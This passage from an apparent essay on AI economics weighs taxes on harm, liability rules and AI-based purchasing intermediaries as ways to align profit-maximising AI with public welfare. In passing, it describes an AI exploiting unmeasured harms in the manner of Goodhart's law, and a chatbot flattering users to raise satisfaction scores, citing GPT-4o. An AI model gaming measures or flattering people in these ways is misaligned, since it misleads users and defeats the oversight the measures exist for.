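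One objection is that people would still own the AI systems and have wants of their own, but this shows only that the economy would serve its owners. A better objection is that governments can share the income. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund, so oil wealth doesn't always lead to neglect. The example also suggests that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives, which is a reason to write the rules for sharing income from AI while governments still depend on workers.

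The argument also assumes that AI will replace most human work, but the evidence so far shows much smaller effects on employment. If people remain useful to companies in many jobs, they will keep much of their current bargaining power. Kulveit and his co-authors can reply that a gradual change would look mild at this stage, but that doesn't make today's small effects evidence for their forecast.

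### Changing what pays

An AI that maximises return will respond to new prices, which makes some problems easier to correct. Suppose it is choosing between two ways of ranking posts on a social network. One earns $10 per user and does $4 of harm to other people, while the other earns $8 and does no harm. Without a tax on harm, the AI chooses the first. With a $4 tax, the first is worth only $6, so the AI chooses the second. The tax puts the external cost, Naudé's C(L), into the AI's calculation, so engineers don't have to teach it to care about outsiders.

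Charging for harm is difficult because officials have to measure it. If they detect and charge for only $2 of the harm, the two options earn the same return, and if they detect less, the AI picks the harmful one. An AI that searches through thousands of options is also more likely than a human manager to find one whose harm nobody measures. Heylighen relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For instance, if a school is judged by test scores, its teachers may teach only what is in the test. Charges therefore suit carbon emissions, which officials can estimate from fuel use, much better than political polarisation.

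Under liability, a court assesses the damage after it happens, so officials don't have to set a price in advance. American law already bans deceptive selling, so the claim about silicone could be illegal. But an AI told to maximise return would treat a fine as a cost. If a false claim earns $100 and the fine is $5,000, lying is profitable whenever the chance of a fine is below 2 percent. Fines therefore have to be higher where violations are hard to detect. Victims also have to be able to show who harmed them, which is feasible for a buyer with a bad watch case but much harder for someone whose country has become more polarised.

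Liability also works poorly for disasters that would cost more than the company responsible is worth, which economists call the judgement-proof problem. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent expected damage worth five times its cost. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers could estimate the risk and pay the claims, but they have little experience of such disasters.

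Both remedies discourage harm but don't reward benefit. Edelman and colleagues propose AI-based intermediaries that would. Each would negotiate for thousands of customers at once and pay suppliers according to how much they improved those customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. A gym, for example, would earn money when its members stayed fit, whereas with a monthly fee it also earns money from members who never come. Customers would also have more bargaining power against a large AI company as a group than individually.

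This would address the problem of purchases that people regret, if anyone could measure the benefit. Edelman and colleagues list how to measure it as an open question, along with how to stop suppliers from manipulating the measurements and who should bear the risk when benefits take years to appear. If an intermediary asked users every week how satisfied they were, a chatbot company could earn more by flattering them, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests. Someone would also have to check that the intermediary was acting for its members.

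Edelman and colleagues think better ways of describing values would help. They cite a method in which an AI interviews people about difficult choices and asks what they would pay attention to when deciding. People who began with a slogan about abortion, for instance, often ended up naming considerations such as a chance to talk to an experienced mentor. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people can agree on a procedure for stating values, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure whether a product has served them. Edelman and colleagues say such approaches are still mostly theoretical.

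As an alternative, they suggest higher taxes on activity that does people little good, such as some financial speculation, or that harms them, such as selling addictive products. A tax wouldn't require a contract with each supplier, but officials would have to decide which products count as addictive, and every company affected would lobby to keep its own off the list.

An intermediary that spends only its members' money would not solve the problem of income. Even if all of treatment B's patients joined one, somebody else would have to add at least $30 a course before anyone developed the treatment. Donors paid a top-up of this kind for each dose of pneumococcal vaccine, but doses are much easier to count than improvements in people's lives.
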